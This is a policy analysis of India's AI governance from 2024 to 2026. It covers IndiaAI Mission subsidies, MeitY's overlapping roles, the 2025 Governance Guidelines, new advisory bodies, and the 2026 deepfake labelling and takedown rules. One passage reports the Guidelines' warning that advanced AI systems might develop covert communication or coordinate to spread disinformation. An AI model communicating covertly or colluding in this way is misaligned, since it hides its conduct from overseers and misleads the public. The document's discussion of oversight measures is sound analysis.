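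In November 2026 Sarvam was offering Chinese models alongside Indian ones through Token Factory, a service that runs on chips in India, according to Business Standard's *Explained* (2026). A hospital could therefore use a Chinese model without sending patients' records abroad. But critics asked why a company that had received public money to free India from foreign AI was building a business on it.

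Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, call such questions legitimate but blame government policy more, because it backs a few chosen companies without building the industry they need. That criticism seems fair, since Sarvam has to earn money from customers who can compare its model with free Chinese ones, and subsidised chips don't change what those customers want.

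### MeitY as promoter, shareholder and regulator

When Vaishnaw promised the consultation paper on AI regulation in October 2026, he said industry would have a large part in carrying out the rules. *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (Aryan, 2026) also reports that the government would guarantee the use of GPUs for up to five years and choose start-ups and companies to bid for official AI projects. Some companies could be helping to carry out MeitY's rules while selling AI to the government and receiving its subsidies.

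If a Sarvam chatbot gave thousands of bank customers false advice about their loans, MeitY would have to decide whether to threaten the company in public, as it threatened Google over Gemini. A harsh response could lower the value of the government's shares in Sarvam and embarrass the officials who chose it from 506 applicants. A foreign competitor might reasonably doubt that MeitY would treat both companies alike.

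The shares are probably a smaller problem than reputation. Even $30 million is little to a ministry with an annual budget of Rs 21,633 crore (roughly $2.4 billion), whereas ministers present the funded models as proof that the Mission works. Officials can also favour a domestic company without owning any of it. In early 2024, before the Mission existed, Krutrim's errors drew much less official attention than Gemini's.

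The best defence of MeitY's double role is that a state can't regulate a technology well if it has no experience of it. MeitY showed that inexperience in March 2024, when it told companies to seek government permission for AI models. Its officials now see what it costs to train a model and which projects fall behind. Funding also gives them influence over the developers they support, which they don't have over OpenAI or Google. MeitY could refuse to pay for the next stage of a model until the model passed a safety test, without needing a new law.

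The defence is right that officials learn from the Mission, but that doesn't justify letting the ministry that owns the shares also enforce the rules. Those officials could teach a separate regulator what they know. India made a similar separation in telecoms in 1997, when Parliament created TRAI to regulate the industry while the telecom department still ran most of the phone network. In 2023, TRAI proposed an independent AI authority, which would have separated the roles in much the same way.

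MeitY also doesn't seem to have used its influence much. The terms reported so far cover milestones, ownership and public use, not safety tests. However, there is no public case of MeitY excusing a company because the ministry had funded it. MeitY has a conflict of interest, but any effect on enforcement remains an inference.

### Tax breaks and investment pledges

The Mission is small compared with what foreign companies might spend. In its February 2026 budget, the government offered a tax holiday until 2047 to foreign companies that provide cloud services from Indian data centres. Menon notes that, to qualify, they must serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller. If an American company ran software for a bank in Singapore from a data centre in Hyderabad, it would pay no Indian tax on the profit. If the bank were in Mumbai, an Indian company would resell the service and pay Indian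 tax on its own profit.

The budget also simplified tax for IT companies. Indian subsidiaries that work for a foreign parent often argue with the tax authorities over how much profit they should declare. Under an optional "safe harbour" (unrelated to section 79 of the IT Act), the authorities will accept a profit margin of 15.5%. The government raised the size limit for using it from Rs 300 crore to Rs 2,000 crore.

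Foreign companies had already pledged large sums. In October 2025, Google pledged $15 billion for an AI centre in Visakhapatnam, Andhra Pradesh. In December, Microsoft pledged $17.5 billion and Amazon $35 billion, though Amazon's figure covers all its Indian businesses. Kashmir Life's *IndiaAI Mission*, reporting a later ministerial reply to Parliament, put the national AI push at $250 billion in its headline. That would be about 200 times the Mission's budget, but companies spread such pledges over many years and can cut them if demand is lower than expected.

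Promises to invest in Indian data centres give companies some influence over AI rules, but perhaps less than the size of the investments suggests. A company that uses its data centre to serve a bank in Singapore cares about electricity, land and tax, and a rule about what chatbots may tell Indian users would hardly affect that business. A company that also sells a chatbot in India, as Google does, has more influence because its executives can raise both subjects at the same meeting. States compete for the same data centres but have little say over the rules in the IT Act.

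### American pressure and the evidence of influence

The United States has pressed India on digital policy since at least 2018, when senators wrote a letter opposing data localisation. In April 2025, during trade talks with Washington, India abolished a 6% tax on online advertising that had fallen mainly on American companies. In a joint statement of February 2026, the two governments agreed to address barriers to digital trade and to work towards digital trade rules as part of a larger agreement. They also planned to increase trade in GPUs.

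That statement named no Indian rule on AI. Its reference to "burdensome practices" in digital trade could cover a licence for AI models or compulsory labels, and an American negotiator might well argue that it does. That possibility gives India a reason to avoid such rules, but the statement is not evidence that the United States has stopped one.

The clearest documented case of influence on the Mission is the suppliers' request to sell computing time abroad. An official confirmed the request and the reason for accepting it, but the change affected the terms of a subsidy rather than the AI rules. The best evidence of influence on the rules is still the Guidelines committee's stated goal of growth, which does not show that any investor asked for a particular rule.

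The timing of the Mission is also evidence against a simple link between seeking investment and regulating lightly. A programme of this size takes months to prepare, so MeitY was almost certainly already planning to subsidise AI companies when it told them to ask permission to release their models.

In February 2026 the government again courted investment while tightening its rules on AI. It announced the tax holiday, hosted an international AI summit in New Delhi, and made labels for AI-generated content mandatory. When companies objected to the content rules, it refused to weaken them, and a meeting attended by Google and Meta ended after 30 minutes "with a firm no", according to a ThePrint headline. Five months later the government moved towards an AI law while still courting the same companies, so the pursuit of investment can't explain why its approach became stricter in 2026.

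## The 2025 decision to issue guidelines instead of a law

On 5 November 2025, while subsidising chips and Indian models, MeitY published the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, its fullest answer yet to whether India needed an AI law. In them, a committee MeitY had appointed found that a separate law "is not needed given the current assessment of risks". Existing regulators would apply existing statutes to AI, and companies would take further precautions voluntarily.

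The decision to issue guidelines instead of a law contradicted what ministers had said in mid-2023, but the change had been gradual. The promised Digital India Act had never appeared, so India was already without an AI law when the Guidelines made that official policy.

### The two texts and their authors

The guidelines began as an effort to regulate AI. In November 2023, the government asked an advisory group under its principal scientific adviser to develop an "AI for India-Specific Regulatory Framework", according to *Brifer on MeitYs Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) by USISPF, a business group that promotes trade between India and the United States. A subcommittee led by Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, wrote the first draft.

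MeitY published that draft on 6 January 2025. It initially allowed three weeks for comments, according to Storyboard18's *MeitY releases AI Governance Guidelines report*, and later extended the deadline to 27 February. The subcommittee proposed a permanent committee to coordinate AI policy across ministries. It based its recommendations largely on the 2019 AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to Mondaq's *AI Governance Guidelines*.

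In July 2025 MeitY appointed a new eleven-member committee, chaired by Ravindran, to review the comments and write the final text. Two others from his subcommittee joined him: Debjani Ghosh, a NITI Aayog fellow who had run the software industry body Nasscom, and Sharad Sharma, co-founder of the technology think tank iSPIRT. The newcomers included Amlan Mohanty, who had co-written the 2024 Carnegie India study, and the lawyer Rahul Matthan.

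Five of the eleven members worked for or advised MeitY or IndiaAI, including IndiaAI's chief operating officer. Officials responsible for subsidising AI companies therefore helped decide how strictly to regulate them. No member came from a digital rights group or a sectoral regulator.

LexisNexis (2025) called the guidelines a "significantly changed revision" of the January draft and described their approach as hands-off. They kept the draft's coordinating body under another name. The principles changed more, because the committee adapted a set from the Reserve Bank of India that includes "Innovation over Restraint", whereas none of the OECD's five principles ranks innovation above caution.

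The committee's terms of reference had steered it towards guidelines. They called for a framework that promotes innovation while mitigating risks, and for practical guidelines that would help Indian firms compete, but not for a bill.

### Whose requests reached the final text

More than 2,500 submissions arrived from companies, industry associations, universities, think tanks and others. The committee did not say which submissions led to which changes, but some of the requests can be compared with what it wrote.

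The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF, 2025) asked for "enforceable legal standards". It wrote that existing law often fails to anticipate problems such as mass data scraping, automated profiling and biased algorithms in gig work. It called self-regulation a helpful start but not enough. The committee instead chose voluntary measures, though it said that binding enforcement might be necessary later.

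Internet Governance Project's *India's Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025) urged MeitY to refer to "advanced machine learning" instead of AI, since people had been using such applications for 30 years. The committee kept the term AI and wrote that the technology was now advancing at an unprecedented pace. Its decision to regulate uses of AI and not the technology itself fits the submission's argument. But Satish and Syal had already recommended supervision by sectoral regulators in 2021, so the decision is not evidence that the submission changed anything.

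In August 2025 the Internet and Mobile Association of India, which represents online companies, raised concerns about how a clause of the DPDP Act would affect the training of AI models. The committee cited a news report of the complaint when it listed the Act's research exemption among the questions that needed more discussion, but it did not promise a wider exemption.

The Guidelines contain many more traces of the members' own work. On voluntary measures, the committee cited a paper by Mohanty. On a database of AI incidents, it cited a then-unpublished framework that Ravindran had co-written and an article by another member, Avinash Agarwal. On building legal rules into software, it cited an essay by Matthan and a set of answers that iSPIRT had published in September 2025, while the committee was at work. Experts naturally cite what they know, and MeitY presumably chose these people for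 their expertise. Still, the most distinctive ideas in the Guidelines seem to have come from the committee's members rather than the public consultation.

### Principles borrowed from a bank regulator

In December 2024 the Reserve Bank announced a committee on responsible AI in finance, known as the FREE-AI Committee. Its report of August 2025 set out seven principles, or "sutras", which MeitY's committee adapted for the whole economy:

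- Trust is the foundation of AI development and use.
- People come first, and humans should have final control over AI systems as far as possible.
- Innovation takes priority over restraint.
- AI should be fair and should not discriminate.
- Developers and the organisations that use AI should be accountable.
- Users and regulators should be able to understand how a system works, as far as this is technically feasible.
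- Systems should be safe, resilient and environmentally sustainable.

The third principle puts responsible innovation before "cautionary restraint" only if all other things are equal. Suppose health officials could let rural clinics use a diagnostic chatbot now, or make them wait a year for a trial. If the expected benefits and harms of the two options were about the same, the officials should let the clinics go ahead. In practice nobody would know the harms precisely, so the principle's main effect is that an official who wants to delay the chatbot must justify the delay.

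This makes more sense in banking than elsewhere. The Reserve Bank already supervises banks closely and can penalise them, and its committee combined its principles with stricter measures, including an AI policy that each bank's board would approve and review every year, and a tiered system for reporting AI failures. MeitY's committee was applying the principles to areas such as recruitment software and general-purpose chatbots, where no regulator has comparable powers over companies.

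The same difficulty affects a recommendation on penalties. The Reserve Bank's committee wanted a "tolerant" approach to first-time or one-off errors by AI, and MeitY's committee noted this approvingly, though it added that the rule of law was paramount. A supervisor that receives regular reports from a bank can tell whether an error is the first, but a regulator without such reports could mistake a company's repeated error for a first one.

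### Uses, liability and voluntary measures

If a bank uses a language model to assess loans, the Reserve Bank should deal with any harm. If a hospital uses the same model to summarise patients' records, health authorities should be responsible. Each regulator knows its own industry, and Parliament does not have to write a definition of AI that will still make sense in five years.

This approach is weak against dangers that come from the model itself. A model that could help an amateur break into a power grid's computers would be dangerous before any bank or hospital had used it. No sectoral regulator would be responsible for examining it before release, and CERT-In, the national computer emergency team, would become involved only after an attack or the discovery of a vulnerability.

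The committee relied on voluntary codes, technical standards and self-certification to reduce such risks. It suggested rewarding companies that adopted them with official certificates, technical help, access to regulatory "sandboxes" and venture capital. Rivals, civil society and parliamentary committees would put pressure on companies that did not. Some measures could become compulsory as the industry matured. The committee also told regulators to avoid "mandatory approvals, licensing conditions, etc." unless they were necessary, which amounts to rejecting what MeitY had demanded in March 2024.

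Some of its recommendations sound much firmer. It proposed to "mandate" complaint procedures and "require" human oversight in sensitive sectors, but it did not say which law would make either compulsory, so a company could reasonably read both as advice.

The committee favoured a graded system of liability, in which responsibility depends on what a company did, how much risk there was and how careful it had been. If a developer tested a diagnostic tool only on adults and said so clearly, and a hospital then used it on a child and missed a tumour, the hospital would bear most of the responsibility. The developer would bear more if it had hidden the tool's limits. The graded system improves on NITI Aayog's 2018 proposal, which concentrated on whether the developer had been negligent. But the committee offered no method for dividing damages and left the details to later work.

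The committee also proposed a national database of AI incidents, which would collect reports from smaller databases run by regulators and other authorised bodies. Companies could report their own failures confidentially and without fear of penalties, but they would not have to report, for example, that a chatbot had given dangerous medical advice. Indian law is much stricter about hacking, since CERT-In requires organisations to report cybersecurity incidents within six hours.

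The committee based its finding that no separate law was needed on the "current assessment of risks", even though it said India lacked empirical evidence of the harm AI was causing. It recommended the database to collect that evidence, and also recommended that India develop its own system for classifying AI risks.

The committee could reply that Parliament would have been guessing too, and that the committee had ruled out a law only for now. That is a fair defence of waiting, but it would be stronger if the committee had wanted the database running quickly. The action plan schedules only the groundwork for the short term and the working system for the medium term.

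### Building legal rules into software

The committee was most enthusiastic about a "techno-legal" approach, designing a system so that it automatically does what the law requires. India has some experience with this from its digital public infrastructure, the shared systems for identity and payments that hundreds of millions of people use.

Its main example was the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), a system for sharing data with permission that India first used in finance. A shopkeeper who wants a loan can use it to show a lender her bank statements. She consents electronically, and the system creates a digital token that records what she has agreed to share. The system gives the lender access only to that data, so the shopkeeper does not have to rely on a promise that the lender will leave her other records alone.

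The committee considered using a version of DEPA for training AI models. For example, a hospital might let a developer train on patients' scans only if the patients had agreed, and an auditor could check the record afterwards. A company could find this a much easier way to comply with the DPDP Act than asking each patient separately.

The committee acknowledged that privacy-protecting techniques can make a model perform worse on some tests. It also acknowledged that DEPA controls only what goes into a model and so could not stop a properly trained diagnostic tool from giving worse advice to women than to men. The committee therefore wanted audits for bias and specific regulation of high-risk uses as well.

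DEPA is also limited because it works only if data holders agree to use it. Chatbot developers get much of their training data from public web pages, which they can scrape without asking for a token.

### The passage on loss of control

The committee listed loss of control over AI systems as one of six main risk categories, alongside malicious use, discrimination, lack of transparency, systemic risks and threats to national security. Including it was new for an Indian policy document of this kind, since NITI Aayog had limited its 2021 principles to narrow systems. The committee warned that advanced systems might develop covert ways of communicating or work together to spread disinformation. It also cited a survey in which some experts expected AI to outperform humans at scientific research and creative work within a decade.

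The committee's remedies were more conventional. It said people should be able to review and override AI decisions at critical points. Where a system acts too fast for this, as in high-speed share trading, the committee suggested automatic checks and "circuit breakers" that stop the system when something goes wrong. In critical sectors, it wanted regular testing, monitoring and records that an auditor could follow.

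These are sensible precautions for an Indian bank or power company that uses AI. They would be less effective for a frontier model that a company trains and runs in California. A circuit breaker works on a stock exchange because the exchange controls the trading, but an Indian regulator has no such control over computers in California. The passage contains no request that developers test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it in India, and no guidance on what should happen if it fails.

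### Whether existing law is enough

One argument for using existing law is that most harmful acts are illegal however people commit them. Someone who clones a businessman's voice and tricks his accountant into sending money has committed fraud, and the police do not need an AI law to prosecute. MeitY made this argument in the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), where it called the IT Act "technology neutral". Existing law also applies immediately and has decades of court decisions behind it, while courts would take years to interpret a new statute.

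The committee supported its finding with a list of harms and the laws that cover them. Some entries are convincing. The criminal code and the IT Act apply to deepfakes that impersonate people, and consumer law covers false advertising about what an AI product can do.

Other entries are weaker. For biased recruitment software, the committee listed four statutes, which cover disability, transgender people, wages, and atrocities against historically oppressed castes and tribes. None is aimed at religious discrimination, so it is unclear which would help a Muslim applicant whom a company's software rejected because of his name. He would also have to find out that software had made the decision.

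The committee itself gave an example of a gap. Indian law bans prenatal tests that reveal a foetus's sex, because some parents use them to abort girls. AI that analyses medical images might also reveal the sex, so the committee wanted the government to review the ban. It called for an urgent review of other relevant laws as well.

The most serious objection is that India seldom enforces the laws it has. The committee cited the DPDP Act as the existing law that governs training on people's data without their consent. But the Act was not in force on the day the Guidelines came out, and its consent duties are still not in force.

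The committee acknowledged that existing laws would be effective only if regulators enforced them predictably and on time. The government's February 2026 summary of the *India AI Governance Guidelines* added that ensuring accountability in practice was "challenging" and that users often lacked an effective way to complain. But the same overworked courts and agencies would have to enforce an AI law, so poor enforcement is a reason to pay for more investigators, whichever law they use.

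The committee left open the possibility of later legislation. Its action plan listed a review of legal gaps in the short term, amendments to existing laws in the medium term and new laws "to account for emerging risks and capabilities" in the long term, but gave no dates. Just eight months later, Krishnan, who wrote the foreword, was ready to consider a separate law.

### The new institutions

Existing regulators would need coordination and expertise to handle AI. The committee therefore proposed an AI Governance Group to set policy across the government, a Technology and Policy Expert Committee to advise it, and a larger role for the IndiaAI Mission's new AI Safety Institute.

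In April 2026 MeitY created the first two, with some important changes. The table compares the committee's suggestions with the membership given in Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* and in MeitY's order, *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026).

| | Proposed in November 2025 | Created in April 2026 |
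|---|---|---|
| Name of the main group | AI Governance Group | AI Governance and Economic Group |
| Chair | Principal scientific adviser | IT minister |
| Ministries and departments | IT, home affairs, external affairs, science, telecoms | IT, economic affairs, science, telecoms |
| Regulators | Reserve Bank, SEBI, TRAI, the competition authority, the Data Protection Board and others | None |
| Other members | NITI Aayog, the principal scientific adviser's office | NITI Aayog, the principal scientific adviser, the chief economic adviser, the National Security Council Secretariat |
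| Expert committee | Specialists in AI research, engineering, law, public administration and national security | The IT ministry's top civil servant, two academics and representatives of three industry bodies |

IAPP described the new group as India's first formal, top-level body for coordinating AI policy across the government. A minister chairing the group can probably get other departments to cooperate more easily than a scientific adviser could. But Vaishnaw's ministry also funds AI companies, and he runs the railways and information ministries too.

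Leaving out the regulators is harder to justify. The Guidelines depend on the Reserve Bank, SEBI and others to police AI in their own industries, but none of them belongs to the group meant to coordinate them. The group can still consult them. The group also gained economic tasks that the committee had not proposed, such as predicting job losses and sorting uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer".

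The six-member expert committee includes representatives of three industry bodies: Nasscom, the Data Security Council of India (which Nasscom set up) and MAIT, which represents hardware manufacturers. Its two academics are Ravindran and Rajat Moona, director of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar. Consumer and digital rights groups have no seat. MeitY called the members a "carefully selected group of experts", according to News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026). The appointments show that industry bodies had excellent access by April 2026, but the appointments came too late to explain the Guidelines.

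That access did not guarantee light regulation either. Within about two weeks, officials expected the new group to push for a single legal framework covering every company that offered AI tools in India (Aryan, 2026, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*). One official said AI presented "a different set of challenges" from those that existing internet rules addressed. The committee had reached nearly the opposite conclusion less than six months earlier.

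### The AI Safety Institute

The AI Safety Institute would need to understand frontier models. Rajya Sabha's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) records that in December 2024 the opposition MP Derek O'Brien asked whether the government saw the institute as an adviser and not a regulator. The Guidelines gave it an advisory role, saying it should test AI systems, study new risks, draft standards, train officials and represent India in the international network of such institutes. The committee did not propose any power for it to demand access to a model, so it would depend on developers to grant access voluntarily.

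MeitY told the parliamentary committee that the Institute would have a "hub and spoke" structure, in which a small centre within the IndiaAI Mission would coordinate universities and companies working on individual projects. A related call for proposals on responsible AI had drawn more than 2,000 responses, from which MeitY chose eight projects. One is on "machine unlearning", or removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. Unlearning research is useful, but it doesn't test whether a new model can help someone build a weapon.

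The Mission's budget for safe and trusted AI, which funds both the Institute and such projects, is about Rs 4 crore a year. That would rent about 33 H100 chips for a year at the Mission's prices, with nothing left for salaries. The Mission agreed to pay nearly five times that budget's five-year total towards computing for one start-up, Sarvam.

In October 2026, almost a year after the committee had called the Institute "recently established", the Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* warned that if India waited, others would decide what AI safety meant for the developing world. India already had an institute on paper, but it was evidently easy to overlook. There is no public evidence that it has tested a frontier model before release or that any developer has agreed to such testing, and it is unclear how many people work there.

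### How far limited capacity explains the decision

The committee's stated reasons for avoiding a law were that existing statutes covered many of the risks and that economic growth was the main goal. It cited limited regulatory capacity, and the lack of a lead regulator for emerging technologies, only as reasons for government bodies to work together.

A shortage of experts does not clearly favour the committee's approach. If the Reserve Bank, SEBI, the telecom regulator and the health authorities must each supervise AI, each needs people who understand it. A single regulator could put those people in one office and lend them to the other regulators.

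In *Is India a Flailing State?* (2009), the economist Lant Pritchett argued that India's elite institutions were capable but had lost reliable control over the officials who carry out policy. In *Why Does the Indian State Both Fail and Succeed?* (2020), the political scientist Devesh Kapur found that the state does better at large tasks with a clear end, such as running an election, than at services it must deliver every day, such as teaching children. He also thought it managed the national economy better than it provided local services.

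On this view, writing the Guidelines was easy compared with getting police officers and labour inspectors across India to recognise harm done by AI. Supervising frontier models, however, would involve only a handful of companies and perhaps a hundred specialists in one or two cities, which is closer to central banking than to running village schools. India could probably build a body to do this if it paid for one, so the small budget for safety looks more like a choice than an unavoidable limit.

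The wish for investment explains the decision better. The committee recommended special schemes to attract investment at every level of the AI industry, and argued that innovation would take off only when the world saw India as a hub for AI. Two of its six groups of recommendations, on infrastructure and training, were mainly about spreading the technology. Companies also pressed for this outcome and had little reason to complain about it, but the evidence that they changed the text is limited to small points such as the research exemption.

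Electoral and federal politics had little visible effect on the Guidelines. The state of Bihar began voting the day after MeitY published them, but the committee proposed no special rules for elections and treated state governments mainly as partners in spreading AI.

Outside events probably affected the timing of the Guidelines more than their content. India was due to host an international AI summit in February 2026, and the committee wanted India to "deliver tangible outcomes" there. The government's summary, issued for the summit, described the Guidelines as "releasing in AI Impact Summit 2026", although MeitY had published them three months earlier.

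## Labels for synthetic media and payment for training data, 2025 to 2026

While one government committee was finishing its argument against a separate AI law, other officials were writing binding rules for AI companies. On 22 October 2025, two weeks before the Governance Guidelines came out, MeitY published draft rules that would require platforms to label realistic AI-generated media. In December, a committee under the industry department proposed that AI developers pay royalties on the copyrighted work they train on. The labelling rules took effect in February 2026, but the royalty scheme is still a proposal.

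The government's February 2026 summary of the *India AI Governance Guidelines* listed the labelling rules, then five days old, among the existing laws that in its view made a new statute unnecessary.

### The October draft

MeitY had issued advisories since 2024 asking platforms to label deepfakes. In its explanatory note for the draft, the ministry cited the growing misuse of synthetic media to spread misinformation, according to Nishith Desai Associates' *Proposed rules for AI generated content amid deepfake concerns*. The ministry initially gave the public until 6 November to comment, the day after the Guidelines were due to appear.

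MeitY's draft *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025) defined its central term, "synthetically generated information", as information that someone creates or alters with a computer so that it "reasonably appears to be authentic or true". This extremely broad definition covered text as well as pictures, and harmless changes as well as harmful ones. A restaurant owner who brightened a photo of a dosa on his phone would arguably have produced synthetically generated information.

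The draft would have required any service whose tools could make such material to mark it with a label or a permanent identifier. The mark had to cover at least 10% of a picture's area or the first 10% of a recording's length. On a vertical phone video 1,920 pixels tall, that equals a strip 192 pixels high across the full width. A four-minute song would have opened with a 24-second warning. Services could use metadata, which is information stored inside a file, but it had to be visible or audible, which removed its main advantage of leaving the picture unchanged.

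Social networks with more than five million registered users in India would also have had to ask users whether their uploads were synthetic, check the answers with technical tools, and label synthetic posts. A network that knowingly let unlabelled synthetic material through would have failed in its due diligence and risked losing its safe harbour.

WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation that helps people use video as evidence, told MeitY that it appreciated the government's intent. Technology companies objected to the fixed label size and the broad definition.

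### What changed in February

MeitY notified the final rules on 10 February 2026. The table compares the draft with the final rules, based on descriptions by Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* and the law firm Freshfields. The earlier deadlines come from MeitY's FAQ, *IT Act & Rules*.

| Subject | October 2025 draft | February 2026 rules |
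|---|---|---|
| Material covered | Any information that reasonably appears authentic | Sound and images that could pass for a real person or event |
| Exclusions | None | Good-faith editing, accessibility improvements, some documents and teaching material |
| Label | At least 10% of the area or running time | "Prominent", with no fixed size |
| Metadata or identifier | An alternative to a label | Needed as well as a label, where feasible |
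| User declarations | Large social networks must ask for them and check them | The same |
| Removal after a court order or official notice | No change from 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Removal of nudity, impersonation and morphed images after a complaint | No change from 24 hours | 2 hours |

The companies got a more flexible labelling requirement and a much narrower definition of synthetic media. The definition no longer covers a brightened photo of a dosa or any text a chatbot writes, although older rules on unlawful text still apply.

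After consulting the public about labels, MeitY also cut platforms' time for removing unlawful content by more than 90%, a change that had not been in the draft. LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling* (2026) points out that the new deadlines cover all content, not only AI-generated posts. The government had presented the measure as a response to deepfakes, but it also sped up the removal of genuine videos and ordinary written posts.

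Companies had ten days to prepare. MeitY also seems to have rushed, since it had to correct the rules six days after they took effect. The notification had cited India's code of criminal procedure instead of its criminal code, according to MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026).

The final rules also require services to take technical measures against certain kinds of synthetic material, whether or not it is labelled. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* describes this as a wider duty to detect such material proactively. The banned kinds include sexual images of children, forged documents, deceptive depictions of real people, and material about making or obtaining explosives and weapons. The ban on explosives and weapons material is about as close as Indian law comes to restricting dangerous uses of a general-purpose model. However, because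 the definition excludes text, the ban would cover a generated video showing how to build a bomb but not a chatbot's written instructions.

Another gap is that the duty to label falls on intermediaries, and a stand-alone image generator may not be one, for the same reason that a chatbot may not be. Someone who runs a downloaded model on a laptop doesn't deal with any intermediary until the picture goes online. In these cases labelling depends on the social network, which has to rely on the uploader's honesty or on detection software that a determined forger can often fool.

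### One complaint, hour by hour

Suppose a man uploads a fake nude video of Kavita, a teacher in Nagpur, to a large social network at 8 pm on a Monday. The network asks whether the video is synthetic, and he answers no. Its software is supposed to check his answer before the video appears but misses the forgery, so the video goes up without a label.

At 9 pm a friend warns Kavita about the video, and she complains to the network. The network has two hours to take it down because it shows nudity. Under the old rules, the network would have had until 9 pm on Tuesday, by which time her pupils' parents might all have seen the video.

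The video should be gone by 11 pm. The network may also have to suspend the man's account, and it must preserve evidence such as its logs. If the law requires it, the network must give Kavita or the authorities information that identifies him.

At 11.30 pm she finds a copy on a second network. Her first complaint doesn't cover it, so she has to complain again, and the second network has until 1.30 am. If people are sharing the video in private messages, she may never find out where to complain.

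On Tuesday morning she goes to the police. At 10 am an authorised officer sends a notice to a third site that has ignored her, and that site must remove the video by 1 pm. Before February it would have had until 10 pm on Wednesday. The three hours start only when the site receives the notice, so if the police had taken a week to send it, the site would not have broken this deadline.

Social networks now have 36 hours, down from 72, to deal with something a user reports as misinformation, such as a written post falsely claiming that the user's school has dismissed her. For most other complaints, they have seven days, down from 15.

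A site that misses its deadline can lose its safe harbour for that post. Kavita would still have to sue, prove that she was wronged and wait for a court to decide.

The new deadlines are an improvement for someone in her position. Officials argued that 36 hours was too long once something had gone viral (Singh 2026, *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*). They were clearly right about fake nudes, which are easy to recognise and have no public value, but many other posts are harder to judge.

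### The removal portal and the courts

Government officials have two ways to get a post taken down. Section 69A of the IT Act lets the Union government order sites to block content on listed grounds such as national security. Section 79 is less direct, since a platform loses safe harbour if it leaves unlawful material up after the government notifies it. Officials send many of these notices through Sahyog, an online portal set up by the home ministry's cyber crime centre, according to Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026).

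Officials can use Section 79 instead of blocking orders. Human Rights Watch's *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026) quotes a description of this route as simpler and faster but "lacking hearings, independent committee review, or public disclosure".

X, the social network, challenged this system in the Karnataka High Court. It argued that section 79 only sets out when a platform is immune from lawsuits and does not give officials the power to order posts removed. To do that, X argued, officials must use section 69A and follow its safeguards. In September 2025 the court rejected the challenge and described Sahyog as serving the public good. It also held that X, as a foreign company, could not rely on the constitutional right to free speech, which belongs to citizens.

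The person who wrote the post is usually a citizen and could rely on the right, but often doesn't know that the government asked for the post's removal. The company knows about the notice but can't invoke the right.

The government has also lost in court. In April 2023 MeitY amended the IT Rules so that an official fact-check unit could mark posts about the Union government's work as fake, false or misleading. A platform that left such a post up would have risked losing its safe harbour. The comedian Kunal Kamra and several press organisations sued. Two judges of the Bombay High Court disagreed in January 2024, and a third ruled against the government that September. He found that the amendment violated the rights to equality and free speech, went beyond the IT Act, and used words too vague to apply.

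The Bombay ruling limits what MeitY can do through rules, but it probably doesn't threaten the labels. The judge objected to the government deciding what was true about itself, whereas the labels only show how a picture was made. The three-hour deadline is more open to legal challenge because it forces platforms to accept an official's view of what is unlawful before anyone can contest it. No court seems to have ruled on the 2026 rules yet.

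### The free-speech objection

A comedian might post a prominently labelled AI-generated video of a state's chief minister singing about potholes. If the minister's supporters report it as impersonation, a moderator has two hours to decide whether it is satire. The video may be in a language that few of her colleagues speak.

Under the rules, a platform does not lose its safe harbour for removing such material in compliance with them. It may be liable, however, if a moderator wrongly leaves a post up. The platform loses almost nothing by deleting a lawful joke, so the sensible commercial policy is to delete whenever there is doubt. Short deadlines make this worse because they leave no time to ask a lawyer. Small platforms have the most difficulty because they need moderators working all night but have far fewer users to pay for them.

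There is some evidence that platforms are removing much more. Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, 194 times the 28,000 it restricted in the same months of 2025, according to Surya and Usmani in *Blocked, never told why*. The three-hour rule did not apply until 20 February, so the whole increase can't be attributed to it. The total also doesn't show how many of the items were deepfakes, scams or copies of one another. Neither Meta's users nor the public can see the notices that would explain the increase. Singh, in *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’*, reports that officials are getting platforms to restrict or take down posts by political parties, which can afford lawyers unlike most users, and by journalists, activists and media organisations.

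The government defends the speed partly by citing the danger. According to IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026), Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, told the Lok Sabha in August 2026 that the government was aware of the threat from synthetic audio, video and text, and that labels would help users avoid deception. His mention of text is odd, since MeitY had just left text out of the definition.

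In separate amendments that took effect on 15 November 2025, MeitY allowed only senior officers to send removal notices and required them to give reasons. The government says on its Digital India site that the changes make removals "transparent, proportionate and accountable". They are useful limits on careless officials, but they don't give the author of a post a hearing.

In December 2026 MeitY went a little further and called on platforms to show affected users the notices, including the alleged violation. Hindustan Times notes that this does not cover blocking orders under section 69A. Because it is only an advisory, platforms that must remove a post within three hours are still not legally required to tell its author why.

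### Proposals that MeitY has not finished

The February text sets no minimum time for a label to stay on screen. MeitY later proposed that labels remain visible throughout a video, which would help viewers who see only a clip from the middle. It would also inconvenience film-makers, who might have to keep a label on screen for an entire scene because of one synthetic crowd. The proposal does not seem to have taken effect.

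The draft of 30 March 2026 matters more, because it would make obeying MeitY's advisories a condition of safe harbour. SFLC.in, a digital rights group, objects that the government must lay rules under the IT Act before Parliament for thirty days but can issue an advisory without showing it to Parliament. If the draft had been in force in March 2024, the demand for permission to release AI models might have bound every intermediary from the day MeitY sent it. The draft requires advisories to be consistent with the IT Act, so a company could have argued that the demand had no basis in the Act, but it would have had to risk its safe harbour to test that argument.

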